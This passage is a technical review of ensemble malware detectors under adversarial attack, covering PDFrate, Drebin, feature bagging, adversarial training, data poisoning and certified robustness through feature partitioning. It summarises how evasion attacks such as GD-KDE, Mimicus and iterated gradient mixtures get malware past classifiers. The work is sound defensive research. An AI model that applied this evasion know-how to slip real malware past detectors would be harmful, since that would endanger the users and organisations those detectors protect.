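The embedded PDF evaded both classifiers because it was inside a compressed part of the outer document, which PDFrate did not decompress. None of the 202 features described the malicious content. Every member used the features of a mostly benign document, so the members agreed. Adding members or dividing the features differently would not have helped. When Smutz and Stavrou extracted the embedded PDF and submitted it separately, the Contagio classifier scored it at 97.6% and the University classifier at 100%. They note that organisations usually run PDFrate inside a larger system that unpacks such files.

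Against the other two attacks, the University classifier did much better than the Contagio classifier. Smutz and Stavrou attribute this to the University classifier's stronger training data. In their 2015 report, they add that its developers had retrained it after Maiorca and colleagues submitted their attack documents to the website. They do not say whether the new training data included those documents. If it did, the comparison would be unfair to the Contagio classifier.

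### Malware families missing from the training data

To test the method outside PDFs, Smutz and Stavrou built an ensemble version of the Android detector Drebin. They replaced its SVM with a random forest of 1,000 trees and reduced its features to 891, mostly by dropping rare names and specific network addresses. With a majority vote, the forest detected 92.3% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.06%, slightly worse than the original.

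They then left each of 20 malware families out of the training data in turn and tested the forest on the omitted family. On average, the forest was uncertain about 75.2% of a family's apps and called 8.2% malicious, so it flagged 83.4% in all, compared with 50.6% for the original Drebin. The uncertain outcome failed on two families. One had features too weak for Drebin to detect it reliably, and the other was detectable only if the training data included examples of it.

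The comparison favours the forest, because the forest flagged a larger share of benign apps than Drebin did. With the minimum for A at 0.5, it was uncertain about 4.5% of benign apps, a much higher rate than for benign PDFs, and called another 0.35% malicious. That is almost 5% in total, while Arp and colleagues had set Drebin's threshold to flag 1%. Drebin would have caught more of the unknown families with a lower threshold, but Smutz and Stavrou do not report how many. The experiment tested detection of new malware families rather than evasion, since nobody had altered these apps to get past the detector.

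### Dividing the features or the training data

A random forest varies both the training files and the features, so the PDFrate results don't show which of the two makes disagreement informative. Smutz and Stavrou therefore built ensembles of 100 SVMs from PDFrate's features and counted their votes. One set used feature bagging with all the training data, and the other used data bagging with all the features. They tested both on the GD-KDE attack documents, 100 for each level of attacker knowledge. An attack counted as flagged if the ensemble called it malicious or uncertain.

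| What each member received | Attacks flagged, attacker knows features | Attacks flagged, attacker knows features and training data | Ordinary malware classified correctly | Benign documents classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the features | 100 | 99 | 100 | 2 |
| 7.5% of the features | 100 | 100 | 99 | 41 |
| 10% of the features | 99 | 92 | 98 | 93 |
| 12.5% of the features | 5 | 1 | 98 | 94 |
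| 12.5% of the training data | 0 | 0 | 86 | 100 |
| 25% of the training data | 0 | 0 | 87 | 100 |
| 50% of the training data | 0 | 0 | 92 | 100 |
| All the training data | 0 | 0 | 98 | 100 |

The ensembles built by dividing the training data flagged none of the attacks, regardless of how much data each member received. Smutz and Stavrou concluded that feature bagging is critical and data bagging is not particularly important, but they acknowledge that their training data may have been too uniform for data bagging to make the members differ. The use of SVMs may also partly explain the result, because an SVM trained on a different sample with the same features often learns much the same boundary, while a decision tree can change substantially. The result may therefore not apply to data bagging with trees.

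Feature bagging worked only within a narrow range of subset sizes. When each member used 5% or 7.5% of the features, the members disagreed too much for the ensemble to classify most benign documents as benign. The ensemble worked well with 10% but caught almost no attacks with 12.5%. If the members drew from all 202 features, each 2.5-point increase added only about five features per member.

Smutz and Stavrou's outcome breakdown for their best ensemble may help explain this sharp drop. The attacker who knew only the features got 97 uncertain and 3 benign outcomes, and the one who also knew the training data got 92 and 8. (The grid of feature shares gives 99 flagged rather than 97 in the first case. Smutz and Stavrou don't explain the difference, but another random draw of features could produce it.) All but one of the uncertain documents had between 25% and 50% of the votes, so a moderate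 fall in the vote share could push nearly all of them below the lower limit together.

A defender would struggle to find the right share of features without already having the attack documents, because accuracy on ordinary files was almost the same with 10% and 12.5% of the features. The best ensemble also labelled 7 of 100 benign documents uncertain, a much higher rate than the University forest's 0.456% on network traffic.

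### What if the attacker aims at the ensemble?

The GD-KDE documents in these experiments came from an attack on a single SVM, and Smutz and Stavrou do not report optimising any against the 100-SVM ensembles. Their grids therefore measure how well an attack on one SVM transfers to an ensemble, which depends largely on how much the ensemble resembles that SVM. Members trained on all the features probably resemble it closely, and much more than members trained on a tenth of them do. Feature bagging clearly hindered this transfer attack, but the grids do not show how much harder it makes a direct attack on the ensemble.

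Smutz and Stavrou argue that feature bagging makes a GD-KDE attack infeasible because the ensemble has no single predictable boundary. This may not hold if the attacker has a copy of the ensemble. Votes change in jumps, so gradient descent can make little use of them, but each SVM also produces an underlying score that changes smoothly. The attacker could add up these scores and run the attack on the total. If the members are linear, the total is also a linear function of the features, as in Kolcz and Teo's averaged ensembles. Lowering the total does not guarantee that 75 of the 100 members will vote benign, but it gives the attacker a direction to search in.

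*Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of attack on a malware detector paired with a second detector meant to recognise attacks. In an oblivious attack, the attacker tries to evade only the malware detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also tries to keep the second detector's score below its alarm threshold, which is generally harder.

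With mutual agreement, the majority label and the uncertain outcome both depend on the vote share. The attacker needs a vote share below 50% for a benign majority and an A of at least 0.5 to avoid the uncertain outcome, and any vote share of 25% or less meets both conditions. An adaptive attacker therefore has no conflicting goals and only has to keep lowering the vote share. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Huang et al., 2026) describes the method as forcing the attacker to fool multiple diverse models simultaneously. A majority vote also does this, and the uncertain outcome only raises the number of models the attacker must fool.

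The best-informed Mimicus attack comes closest to an adaptive one, because it chose the candidate with the lowest vote share on a near-copy of PDFrate's forest. A stronger attack could achieve more than its 33 evasions out of 100, since Mimicus could influence only 68 of the 202 features and was limited to imitating particular benign documents, according to the 2015 report. An attacker who can query the detector and see the vote share may not need a copy of the forest.

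### Recent detectors that can decline to answer

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested attacks on a malware classifier combined with a drift detector, a separate model that picks out files unlike the training data. Neither was an ensemble. The attacker knew 10% of the training data, trained a surrogate on it and computed one set of feature changes to apply to all the malware. The defender had an analyst examine the 500 files that the drift detector ranked as most unusual. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labelled the malware benign and the drift detector did not rank it among those 500.

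Against the classifier alone, larger changes to the malware generally worked better. On a set of Windows programs, the success rate rose from 77.7% with the smallest permitted changes to 100% with the largest. The effect of adding a drift detector depended on what the detector measured. One detector, CADE, measures a file's distance from the centres of the benign and malicious classes. Very large changes moved the malware far from both centres, so the attack's overall success could fall as the changes grew. The other, Transcendent, relies on distance from a boundary between the two classes. Malware far into the benign side counts as typical by this measure, so moving malware further into that side could help it evade the drift detector as well as the classifier.

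Mutual agreement seems closer to Transcendent in this respect, since a lower vote share brings the attacker nearer to both goals. A measure like CADE's could give an ensemble a check that does not depend on its votes, but it isn't a complete answer because the attacker can train a surrogate for it too. Yang and colleagues trained one for CADE. When the changes were very large, attacks computed on it lost less of their success against CADE than attacks computed on a surrogate of the malware classifier.

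*Quantifiable Uncertainty* (Karbab, 2026) describes MAGMA, a detector that uses votes directly. Five copies of the same language model receive code from a program and similar code from a library of labelled examples, and each votes malicious or benign. The copies differ only in the random choices they make while generating text, so they are not separately trained members. MAGMA measures disagreement by the entropy of the vote, which is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.72 for four to one and 0.97 for three to two. The default limit of 0.80 accepts four-to-one votes and rejects three-to-two votes. Because entropy, like A, depends only on the vote share, any minimum for A above 0.2 and up to 0.6 would do the same.

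With this limit, MAGMA sent 4.2% of the test programs to an analyst and had false positive and false negative rates of 1.6%. A stricter limit, at or below 0.60, reduced these rates to 0.3% and 0.5% but sent 14.8% of the programs to an analyst. Karbab's threat model includes an attacker who must keep the copies in agreement as well as obtain a benign verdict. But these figures come from ordinary held-out programs, so they don't measure how often such an attacker would succeed.

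### Who examines the uncertain files?

An uncertain verdict stops an attack only if someone acts on it. If a mail filter delivers uncertain attachments as usual, all the Mimicus documents counted as uncertain reach their targets. If it blocks them all, false positives increase. Smutz and Stavrou recommend analysing uncertain files again with a different method, such as running them in a controlled environment or giving them to a human expert. They argue that this is practical for an organisation because a good classifier is uncertain about few files.

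The number of files sent for further analysis depends on the detector and its traffic. For every 100,000 benign files, the University classifier would send about 460, and the Android forest about 4,500. Yang and colleagues gave their analyst 500 of 6,212 files (8%) in one dataset and 500 of 4,103 (12%) in the other. An attacker could also send many ambiguous files to use up the analysts' time.

Retraining on uncertain files also carries a risk, because it lets outsiders influence which files enter the training data. Smutz and Stavrou raised this possibility but could not see how an attacker would exploit it. Yang and colleagues simulated a similar situation with their drift detectors, in which the attacker submitted benign programs containing a chosen pattern of features. The defender correctly labelled them benign and added the most unusual ones to the training data, so the classifier learned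 to associate the pattern with benign software. In a test on Android apps where the attacker could add 50 features, malware with the pattern evaded the original classifier 72% of the time and the retrained one 88% of the time. This was close to a worst case, because all 4,000 files added to the training data came from the attacker.

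## Does dividing the training data, or adding attacked examples to it, make an ensemble robust?

Retraining on files from outsiders exposes a detector to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants or alters training examples so that the classifier learns the wrong rule. Dividing the training data among the members of an ensemble is a good defence against poisoning, but it does not necessarily protect against evasion, because the two attacks reach the members in different ways.

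### Poisoned examples and attacked files

In 2020, Levine and Feizi proposed a defence against poisoning called deep partition aggregation. The defender assigns each training example to one of several blocks using a number computed from the example's content, then trains one member on each block and takes a majority vote. Adding or deleting a training example changes only one block, so it can change only one member's vote.

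Suppose 81 of 101 members vote that a file is malicious and 20 vote that it is benign. An attacker who corrupts 30 blocks can shift the vote to 51 against 50 at most, so the verdict is still malicious. Planting or deleting any 30 training examples therefore cannot change the verdict, however badly each one affects the member that receives it. Data bagging protects less well because each training file appears in about 63% of the samples, so one poisoned file would reach about 64 of the 101 members.

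In an evasion attack, the malicious file arrives after training, and all 101 members examine it. If the defender has divided only the data, every member uses every feature, so a single change to the file can affect all of them and the counting argument fails. The argument can work against evasion only if the defender divides the features, so that each changed feature can affect only one member.

### Why members trained on different files fail together

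Different random sets of files from the same collection have nearly the same statistics, so ensemble members trained on them may not differ enough in practice to resist an attack. Suppose 90% of the malware in a collection requests permission to send text messages. If each member is trained on a random block of 1,000 malicious apps, the share in its block will usually be between 88% and 92%, so every member learns to treat this permission as strong evidence of malware.

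For linear members, write member j's weight for feature i as a common part plus a deviation that comes from its own training sample:

wᵢʲ = wᵢ + eᵢʲ

If the attacker adds a set of features to a file, member j's score changes by Σ wᵢ + Σ eᵢʲ over those features. Suppose the attacker adds nine features with a common weight of −0.5 each, and the deviations are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. The common part lowers every member's score by 4.5, while the sum of the deviations has a standard deviation of only 0.3 (0.1 × √9). Nearly all the members' scores therefore fall by between 3.6 and 5.4. Larger training samples make the deviations even smaller. Smaller samples make the members differ more, but also make each one less accurate.

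Nonlinear classifiers have similar problems. Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, note that an attack on one model also works on another if the two have learned similar enough boundaries. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that many altered images that fool one neural network also fool another trained on a separate part of the data. Smutz and Stavrou's data-bagged SVMs, which flagged none of the GD-KDE attacks, fit this pattern. Data bagging slightly improved robustness in Biggio and colleagues' word task, but it also made the averaged weights more even.

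### Two tests of plain ensembles

Two research groups tested ensembles of deep neural networks and reached different conclusions. Neither group describes dividing the files or the features among the members.

In *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Detection Models*, Stokes, Wang and colleagues used 2.37 million Windows files, 43.8% of them malware. Microsoft's antivirus engine ran each file in an emulator and recorded the text strings the file unpacked and the system functions it called. The researchers selected 50,000 binary features from these records. The ensemble took a majority vote of three or five networks. The networks seem to have shared a design and training data, so they probably differed mainly through the randomness of training.

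The simulated attacker could change 20 features, one at a time. The best-informed versions of the attack chose each change using the Jacobian, which gives the rate at which the detector's output changes with each feature. Some of these versions only removed features, some only added them, and some alternated between the two. The ensembles resisted these attacks better than two other defences, which both make a single network's output change more gradually. In the charts, no attack succeeded more than 30% of the time against the undefended networks, 12% against ensembles of three networks, or 10% against ensembles of five.

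Some of that improvement was available without an ensemble. In the charts, single undefended networks with three or four hidden layers had evasion rates of 12% or less, and the highest rates were for networks with one hidden layer. The output of a majority vote changes in jumps, so it has no useful Jacobian, and Stokes and colleagues do not explain how the attacker obtained one for the ensemble. If the attacker used the Jacobian of a single member, the experiment was partly a test of whether attacks transfer between members. Stokes and colleagues concluded that the ensemble only makes evasion more time-consuming for an attacker who uses the Jacobian.

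Podschwadt and Takabi tried to make the members of their ensemble differ by giving them different designs. One network had two layers of 1,000 units, another had eight layers of 64, and the third had two layers, of 256 and 128. They compared this ensemble with a single undefended network and with adversarial training, in which the defender adds attacked examples with their correct labels to the training data. The table shows the evasion rates.

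| Attack | Single network | Ensemble | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 8.7% | 2.7% |
| Add the most influential features, one at a time | 100% | 100% | 27.5% |
| Remove the most influential features, one at a time | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fast gradient sign method, repeated and rounded | 100% | 100% | 7.8% |
| Bit gradient ascent | 11.7% | 100% | 3.9% |
| Bit coordinate ascent | 13.7% | 17.6% | 3.9% |
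| MalGAN | 77.1% | 12.5% | 62.5% |

The ensemble detected slightly more of the ordinary malware but generally did no better under attack, and sometimes did worse. The exception was the MalGAN attack, which trains a neural network to generate changes to the malware. Podschwadt and Takabi describe training this network against a separate detector, so it was probably a transfer attack. If so, the exception is consistent with ensembles being more useful against attackers who do not have the model.

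The single network's figures match those Podschwadt and Takabi report for the smaller of their two datasets, which has only 398 apps and 330 features. They tested on a quarter of the data, which included about 50 malicious apps, so each malicious app accounts for about two percentage points.

Both studies' results are compatible with a plain ensemble that delays evasion without preventing it, even though their conclusions appear to conflict. In the small dataset, the attack that adds features evaded the single network every time, with an average of 13.6 changes. An ensemble that raised the average to 20 would be harder to evade, but the evasion rate would still be 100%. In Stokes and colleagues' experiment, the attacker was much further from complete success after changing 20 of 50,000 features, so a smaller improvement was detectable.

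Podschwadt and Takabi suggested giving the members different features, for example by having some use features obtained by reading a program's code and others use features obtained by running it. They noted that Rosenberg and colleagues had already designed an attack on a pair of classifiers that divided the features this way, so this would not be a complete defence either.

### Training on attacked examples

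In the table, adversarial training did far more than the ensemble to resist most of the attacks, but nothing against the one that removed features. Podschwadt and Takabi point out that it works best against the kinds of attack used in training. Researchers often write the training problem as

min over θ of E[L(F(x), y) + max over x′ of L(F(x′), y)]

Here F is the network, θ its parameters, and L(F(x), y) its loss, which measures how wrong its output is for a file with features x and true label y. E is the average over the training data. For each malicious file, the inner maximisation looks for the permitted change x′ that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts the network to classify both the original and the altered file correctly. No practical method solves the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the defender uses an attack program that finds a good but imperfect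 solution. A different attack may find changes that this program missed.

A network trained only on attacks against itself can also learn to make its gradients uninformative. A white-box attack that relies on these gradients then fails, even though the network still misclassifies examples computed on another model. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which adds attacked examples from other, already trained models to the training data. Despite the name, the finished detector can be a single network. Podschwadt and Takabi describe the method as a defence against black-box attacks, but say that Tramèr and colleagues did not consider attackers who query the target to improve their attack.

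A defender can instead apply adversarial training to a whole ensemble, either by hardening each member separately and then combining them, or by attacking the combined output during training and adjusting all the members together. *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (Li and Li, 2020) cites experiments by Grefenstette and colleagues in which the second method produced more robust ensembles, and uses that method for its own malware detector.

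### Several attacks against several members

Li and Li argued that attackers can combine methods just as defenders can. Their mixture of attacks uses several methods that follow the gradient of the loss in different ways. One changes the most influential feature at each step. Another moves each feature by the same amount in the direction that increases the loss, and a third moves the features in proportion to their influence. A fourth uses Adam, a standard training algorithm that adapts its step sizes. Each method rounds its result to a permitted feature vector.

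In the basic version, the attacker runs all four programs on a malicious file and keeps the result with the highest loss. The iterated version starts again from that result, for up to five rounds, so it can find combinations of changes that no single program would produce. The strongest version also includes GD-KDE, the method that Mimicus used against PDFrate.

Li and Li tested these attacks on two collections of Android apps, using the 10,000 most frequent Drebin-style features. One had 5,615 malicious and 42,333 benign apps from the Drebin dataset. The other had 15,467 malicious and 91,295 benign apps from AndroZoo, a public archive, all dated from the second half of 2017. The attacker could add many kinds of features, hide some function calls and rename some parts of the app.

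The defender used the basic mixture for adversarial training, once with a single network and once with an ensemble of five whose scores were combined in a weighted sum. In a diversified version of the ensemble, the defender also trained four members on a different attack each and the fifth on unaltered apps. The table gives the percentage of 800 malicious test apps that each detector caught. All the attacks in it are white-box except the imitation attack, which Li and Li treat as grey-box, meaning that the attacker knows the dataset, the features and the learning algorithm, but not the defence or the trained parameters.

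| Attack | Drebin: single | Drebin: ensemble | Drebin: diversified | AndroZoo: single | AndroZoo: ensemble | AndroZoo: diversified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 98.1 |
| One feature at a time | 90.1 | 85.3 | 89.8 | 89.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| All features by equal steps | 72.4 | 81.8 | 84.5 | 52.4 | 92.1 | 88.1 |
| Imitation of 30 benign apps, best result | 80.4 | 83.0 | 77.8 | 22.9 | 48.9 | 46.3 |
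| Basic mixture | 71.1 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 42.3 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
| Iterated mixture | 65.1 | 38.3 | 52.8 | 29.8 | 59.6 | 72.8 |
| Iterated mixture with GD-KDE | 63.1 | 36.1 | 51.0 | 19.1 | 36.5 | 30.1 |

An undefended network caught none of the Drebin malware under any of the three mixtures, so adversarial training clearly helped. The benefit of adding an ensemble is much less clear. Under the iterated mixture, the ensemble's detection rate was 27 percentage points lower than the single hardened network's on Drebin, but 30 points higher on AndroZoo.

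The AndroZoo comparison favours the ensemble because its false positive rate was 4.32%, compared with 2.13% for the single hardened network and 0.48% for the undefended one. Some of its extra detections may therefore come from a greater tendency to label any app malicious. On Drebin, the ensemble also had the higher false positive rate, 4.96% against 3.66%, but did worse under the iterated mixture.

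### When does an ensemble help?

Li and Li concluded that an ensemble improves robustness if its members are already robust enough. They supported this with a theorem about the members' errors, where an error is the average squared difference between a network's output and that of an ideal network. If l members have errors that tend to go in the same direction, then

ensemble's error ≥ (best member's error) / l

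With five members, the ensemble's error can't be less than a fifth of the best member's. The theorem therefore limits how much an ensemble can help but doesn't guarantee that it will. If all the members make large errors under attack, the ensemble may too.

The accuracies only partly support the conclusion. On Drebin, the ensemble tended to do better than the single hardened network when the attack ran for few steps and worse when it ran for many, as one would expect if the members could resist only weaker attacks. But the ensemble helped on AndroZoo, even though the iterated mixture was more successful against the single hardened network there than on Drebin. Li and Li do not report the robustness of each member, and the single network is only a rough guide to it because the members were trained differently.

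On attacked Drebin apps, the scores of the ordinary ensemble's members had an average correlation of 0.40 under imitation and 0.18 under the iterated mixture with GD-KDE. The diversified ensemble had higher average correlations, 0.56 and 0.39, although its training was meant to make the members differ.

Correlation measures whether the members' scores rise and fall together from one app to the next, so a low correlation does not necessarily mean that an attack has left most members unharmed. If an attack lowers every member's score by the same amount on every app, the correlation stays the same, but all the members may be fooled. The ordinary ensemble caught 83% of the malware under imitation but only 36.1% under the iterated mixture with GD-KDE, where the correlation was lower.

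The ensembles were much stronger against transfer attacks. Li and Li computed the iterated mixture with GD-KDE on each of the other classifiers and tried the altered Drebin malware on the ordinary ensemble, which caught 97.3% of it. The single hardened network caught 94.2%. When the attacker computed the same kind of attack directly on the ordinary ensemble, it caught only 36.1% of the malware.

Li and Li also sent 800 altered apps to VirusTotal, using their diversified ensemble as the surrogate. Nearly every original app had been detected by at least 25 scanners, but most of the altered ones were detected by fewer than 25. No altered app escaped every scanner. Li and Li tried ten of the altered apps in an emulator and excluded two whose originals would not run. Of the other eight, only three ran, two installed but failed to run, and three did not install. The drop in detections therefore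 does not show how many working malicious apps would evade the scanners.

### Combining feature division with adversarial training

Li and Li trained every member of their ensemble on the full feature set. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware*, proposed adding feature bagging to adversarial training. Their framework also uses a denoising auto-encoder, a network that learns to reconstruct the original features from an altered version.

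When they tested the framework on Drebin, however, they gave every member all the data and all the features, because this had worked better in preliminary experiments. Against nine attacks that used the detector itself, the five-member ensemble caught 89.1% of malware on average, compared with 86.2% for a single network with the same training and auto-encoder. The ensemble did about ten percentage points better against imitation and two attacks that add features one at a time. But it caught only 73.6% against the attack that moves all the features by equal steps, while the single network caught 85.5%.

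An attacker is likely to choose the most effective attack, so the average can be misleading. The single network's lowest detection rate was 69.1%, under imitation, and the ensemble's was 73.6%, a worst-case gain of 4.5 points. An attacker who chose the best attack for each file could do better against either detector.

Li and colleagues used feature bagging in a 2019 competition to sort Windows malware into five types. The organisers had altered some of the test files but did not tell competitors which ones or how. Their winning entry was an ensemble of ten networks, each trained on half of the 106,428 features. After the organisers released the correct labels, Li and colleagues tested a smaller version with five networks, each trained on 80% of the files and half the features.

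| Detector | Accuracy on unaltered files | Accuracy on altered files | Average F1 score on altered files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 96.24% | 63.46% | 35.00% |
| Single hardened network | 95.62% | 75.22% | 59.87% |
| Ensemble of five hardened networks | 95.93% | 76.02% | 62.95% |

The F1 score for a malware type combines the share of that type's files that the detector finds with the share of its labels for that type that are correct. Averaging the score over the five types keeps the most common type from dominating. The ensemble improved both accuracy and average F1 score, but most of the gain over the undefended network came from training on slightly altered examples. While adjusting this training, Li and colleagues tried several single networks, one of which reached 77.11% accuracy on the altered files. This was higher than the ensemble's accuracy, but the network's average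 F1 score was only 56.22%.

The ensemble's members received different files as well as different features, so the experiment does not show which division helped. It also tested only the sorting of malicious files, so it does not measure how often malware passes as benign.

### Finding the smallest successful change

An ensemble that resists the basic mixture may fail against the iterated one, and another attack might do better still. Testing more attacks can show that a detector is weak, but it can't show that no change would evade it. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) presents a way to calculate the smallest change that evades an ensemble of decision trees, assuming the attacker knows the complete model.

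The method works on random forests and other ensembles that add up their trees' outputs. It turns the search into a mixed integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which general-purpose solvers exist. The program has a variable for every test in the trees, equal to 1 if the altered file passes the test and 0 if not. It also has a variable for every leaf (the end of a path through a tree), equal to 1 if the file reaches that leaf.

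These variables must satisfy several constraints to describe a possible result. For example, a file with fewer than five font markers also has fewer than twelve, so the variables for those two tests must be consistent. Exactly one leaf in each tree must be active, and it must match the results of the tests on the path to it. The outputs of the active leaves must also add up to a different verdict from the original one.

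The solver then finds the smallest change that satisfies all the constraints. If the defender measures the change by the number of altered features, the minimum is the hardness of evasion. The method can also weight each feature differently, as in Lowd and Meek's cost function. But it works on feature vectors, so its result describes a real attack only if the constraints also reflect what an attacker can do to a working file.

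Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even finding any input that a tree ensemble gives a desired verdict is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every ensemble. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into trees. Each tree represents one condition and outputs 1 if the input satisfies it. Otherwise it outputs a negative number large enough to outweigh all the other trees, so the total is positive only if the input satisfies every condition. This worst case gives defenders little protection, because the solver took an acceptable time on the tree ensembles that ordinary training produces.

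In a test on handwritten digits, tree ensembles were consistently easier to evade than the other classifiers, which included logistic regression, an SVM and a neural network. The ensembles were about as accurate as the others on ordinary images. The result may not carry over to malware, where many changes would break the file, but it shows that having many members does not by itself make an ensemble robust.

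Kantchelian and colleagues then hardened an ensemble built by boosting, which trains each new tree to correct the combined errors of the earlier ones. Before each round, they added training examples that evaded the ensemble built so far. They generated more than 11 million of these examples with a faster, approximate method. The hardened ensemble was as accurate as before and harder to evade than any other model in the test. Because the added examples evaded the whole ensemble, later trees could correct weaknesses that the earlier ones shared.

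### Combining weak or dissimilar defences

In 2017, He and colleagues tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. According to Li and Li, He and colleagues defeated two methods of detecting altered images. One used an ensemble of specialised classifiers and a general one, and the other simplified an image in several ways to see whether the classifier's output changed. He and colleagues designed their attacks to evade all parts of a defence at once. A component that catches an attack aimed at another component may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who accounts for both.

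The 2025 paper *DeepTrust* proposes detecting Android malware with dissimilar, adversarially trained models that work in sequence rather than voting together. It aims to prevent an attack on one model from also working on the next. A white-box attacker could still compute changes against the entire sequence, much as Li and Li's attacker did against their ensemble. To resist this, the models must be hard to fool with the same change, which differences in their design or training data do not guarantee.

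## Can a feature partition come with a guarantee?

If a defender gives each feature to exactly one member of an ensemble, a small change to a file must leave some members unaffected, whatever attack produced it. This makes it possible to certify robustness, meaning to prove that no change within a stated budget can alter the detector's decision on a given input. The proof only requires counting, so it works for members of any design and holds even against an attacker who knows the complete model.

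### Counting the untouched members

Suppose the attacker can change any b features, each by any amount. Each feature belongs to one block, so the changes reach at most b blocks, and at most b members receive a different input. If there are 2b + 1 blocks, at least b + 1 members receive the same input and cast the same vote as before. With b = 3, for example, there are seven blocks, and at least four members are unaffected.

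In *Feature partitioning for robust tree ensembles and their certification in adversarial scenarios*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2021) build forests of decision trees this way. They call a forest robust if no permitted attack can affect a majority of its trees. Such a forest can still change its verdict, because the unaffected trees may disagree with one another. If seven trees vote 4 to 3 for malicious, the attacker can change the verdict by flipping one malicious vote.

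A correct verdict also requires all 2b + 1 members to be right before the attack. If c of them are right, the attacker can reduce that number to c − b. A majority needs b + 1, so c must be 2b + 1.

The defender can relax this requirement by using more blocks than the budget strictly needs. With T blocks and an attacker who can change k features, the share of members that must be right is

c/T > 1/2 + k/T

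For k = 3, that means 7 of 7 members, 9 of 11, or 14 of 21. But with more blocks, each member has fewer features to learn from.

### A forest built from repeated partitions

In each round, Calzavara and colleagues' training algorithm randomly divides the features into 2b + 1 blocks of nearly equal size and trains one tree on each block. It keeps the new trees only if together they classify the training data more accurately than always guessing the more common class. After r rounds, the forest has r(2b + 1) trees. Each feature belongs to one block per round, so changing b features can affect at most rb trees, the same share as with a single round. Repeating the division makes the forest less dependent on one unlucky split that leaves some trees without useful features.

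None of the test data was malware. The three main datasets describe 178 wines, 569 breast tumours and 4,600 emails, with 13 to 57 features each. Calzavara and colleagues compared forests of about 300 trees and tried every combination of feature changes that could matter to a forest, so their figures are exact for an attacker who knows the model. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack. The settings differ between rows because the researchers tuned each method separately for each budget.

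| Data | Features the attacker can change | Repeated partitions | Feature bagging | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1 | 91.8% → 83.7% | 90.9% → 83.7% | 92.3% → 76.6% |
| Emails | 2 | 86.6% → 78.2% | 90.9% → 73.6% | 90.2% → 44.9% |
| Tumours | 1 | 93.9% → 91.2% | 95.6% → 91.2% | 93.0% → 87.7% |
| Tumours | 2 | 93.0% → 85.1% | 95.6% → 83.3% | 94.7% → 84.2% |
| Tumours | 3 | 93.0% → 81.6% | 95.6% → 65.8% | 93.0% → 61.4% |

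Partitioning and feature bagging did equally well when the attacker could make only one change, but partitioning did better when the attacker could make more. The best partitioned forests always had more blocks than the attacker's budget required, as expected from the formula for c/T. They were usually slightly less accurate than the bagged forests before the attack.

The wine data has only 13 features, too few for partitioning to work well. When the attacker could change three features, accuracy fell to 61.1% with partitioning, 44.4% with feature bagging and zero with the random forest. A detector that always gave the most common answer would have scored about 73%, whatever the attacker changed.

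### Reading the guarantee from the vote

A defender can also calculate a separate guarantee for each file. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) describes a method for doing this called feature partition aggregation. It counts votes as deep partition aggregation does, but divides the features instead of the training examples.

Suppose m members vote malicious and n vote benign, and the attacker then changes features in t blocks. In the worst case, all t of the affected members had voted malicious and now vote benign. The vote becomes m − t against n + t, so the file is still labelled malicious if

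m − t > n + t, or equivalently m − n > 2t

The vote gap m − n must therefore be more than twice the number of blocks touched. Suppose 11 members vote 9 to 2 for malicious, a gap of 7. Changes to three blocks can reduce the vote to 6 to 5 at worst, and the verdict stands. Changes to four blocks can reverse the verdict, 5 to 6, so the certificate for this file is three blocks. A unanimous vote would have given a certificate of five.

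The guarantee is that the verdict won't change, which is useful only if the verdict is correct. If the members vote 9 to 2 that a malicious file is benign, the same calculation certifies that wrong verdict. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test files that the detector both classifies correctly and can certify for a given budget.

Smutz and Stavrou's mutual agreement A is the vote gap divided by the number of members, which is 7/11, or 0.64, in the example. If the operator classes any file with A below 0.5 as uncertain, a benign verdict requires at most two malicious votes. The attacker then has to change at least seven blocks for a benign verdict, although changing one may make the outcome uncertain.

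### Why overlapping features weaken the guarantee

Under feature bagging, one feature can affect many votes. If four of the nine members that voted malicious use the same feature, changing it can reverse the verdict. If each of the 11 members uses a random half of the features, changing three features leaves only about an eighth of the members unaffected on average, whereas a partition leaves at least eight of the 11 unaffected.

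Hammoudeh and Lowd note that finding the best guarantee for overlapping subsets is NP-hard in general. Calzavara and colleagues avoid this problem for decision trees by calculating a guarantee that may be smaller than the best one but is never too large. For each feature, they count the correct trees that test it while classifying the file, and assume that in the worst case changing the feature would make all those trees wrong. An attacker can't both raise and lower the same feature, so the method counts the trees that each direction could affect and uses the larger number.

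The fast version of the method adds up the k largest feature counts. If the total is less than the number of trees the attacker needs to flip, no attack with k changes can succeed. If the total is large enough, a second step checks whether any k features reach enough different trees, since the sum may count a tree twice. Only files that fail both checks need an exhaustive search for an attack.

On the tumour data with k = 3, the fast check took about 3 milliseconds per example and cleared 80% of the examples. Exhaustive search alone took about an hour per example on average, compared with 36 seconds when the quick checks ran first. With 11 blocks per round, the fast check certified an accuracy of 80.7%, close to the exact figure of 81.6%. Five blocks per round were too few to certify any accuracy against three changes, although the forest's exact accuracy under attack was 64.9%.

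### One edit can reach many blocks

Both groups define the attacker's budget as a number of features, but malware authors edit files, and one edit can change many features. If those features are in four different blocks, the edit can reverse the 9-to-2 verdict.

A random partition is likely to spread an edit's side effects across several blocks. Calzavara and colleagues calculated that, with 11 blocks, an attacker who changes five features picked at random reaches at least four blocks about 85% of the time. An edit with five unrelated side effects would therefore usually reach more than the three blocks covered by the example's certificate.

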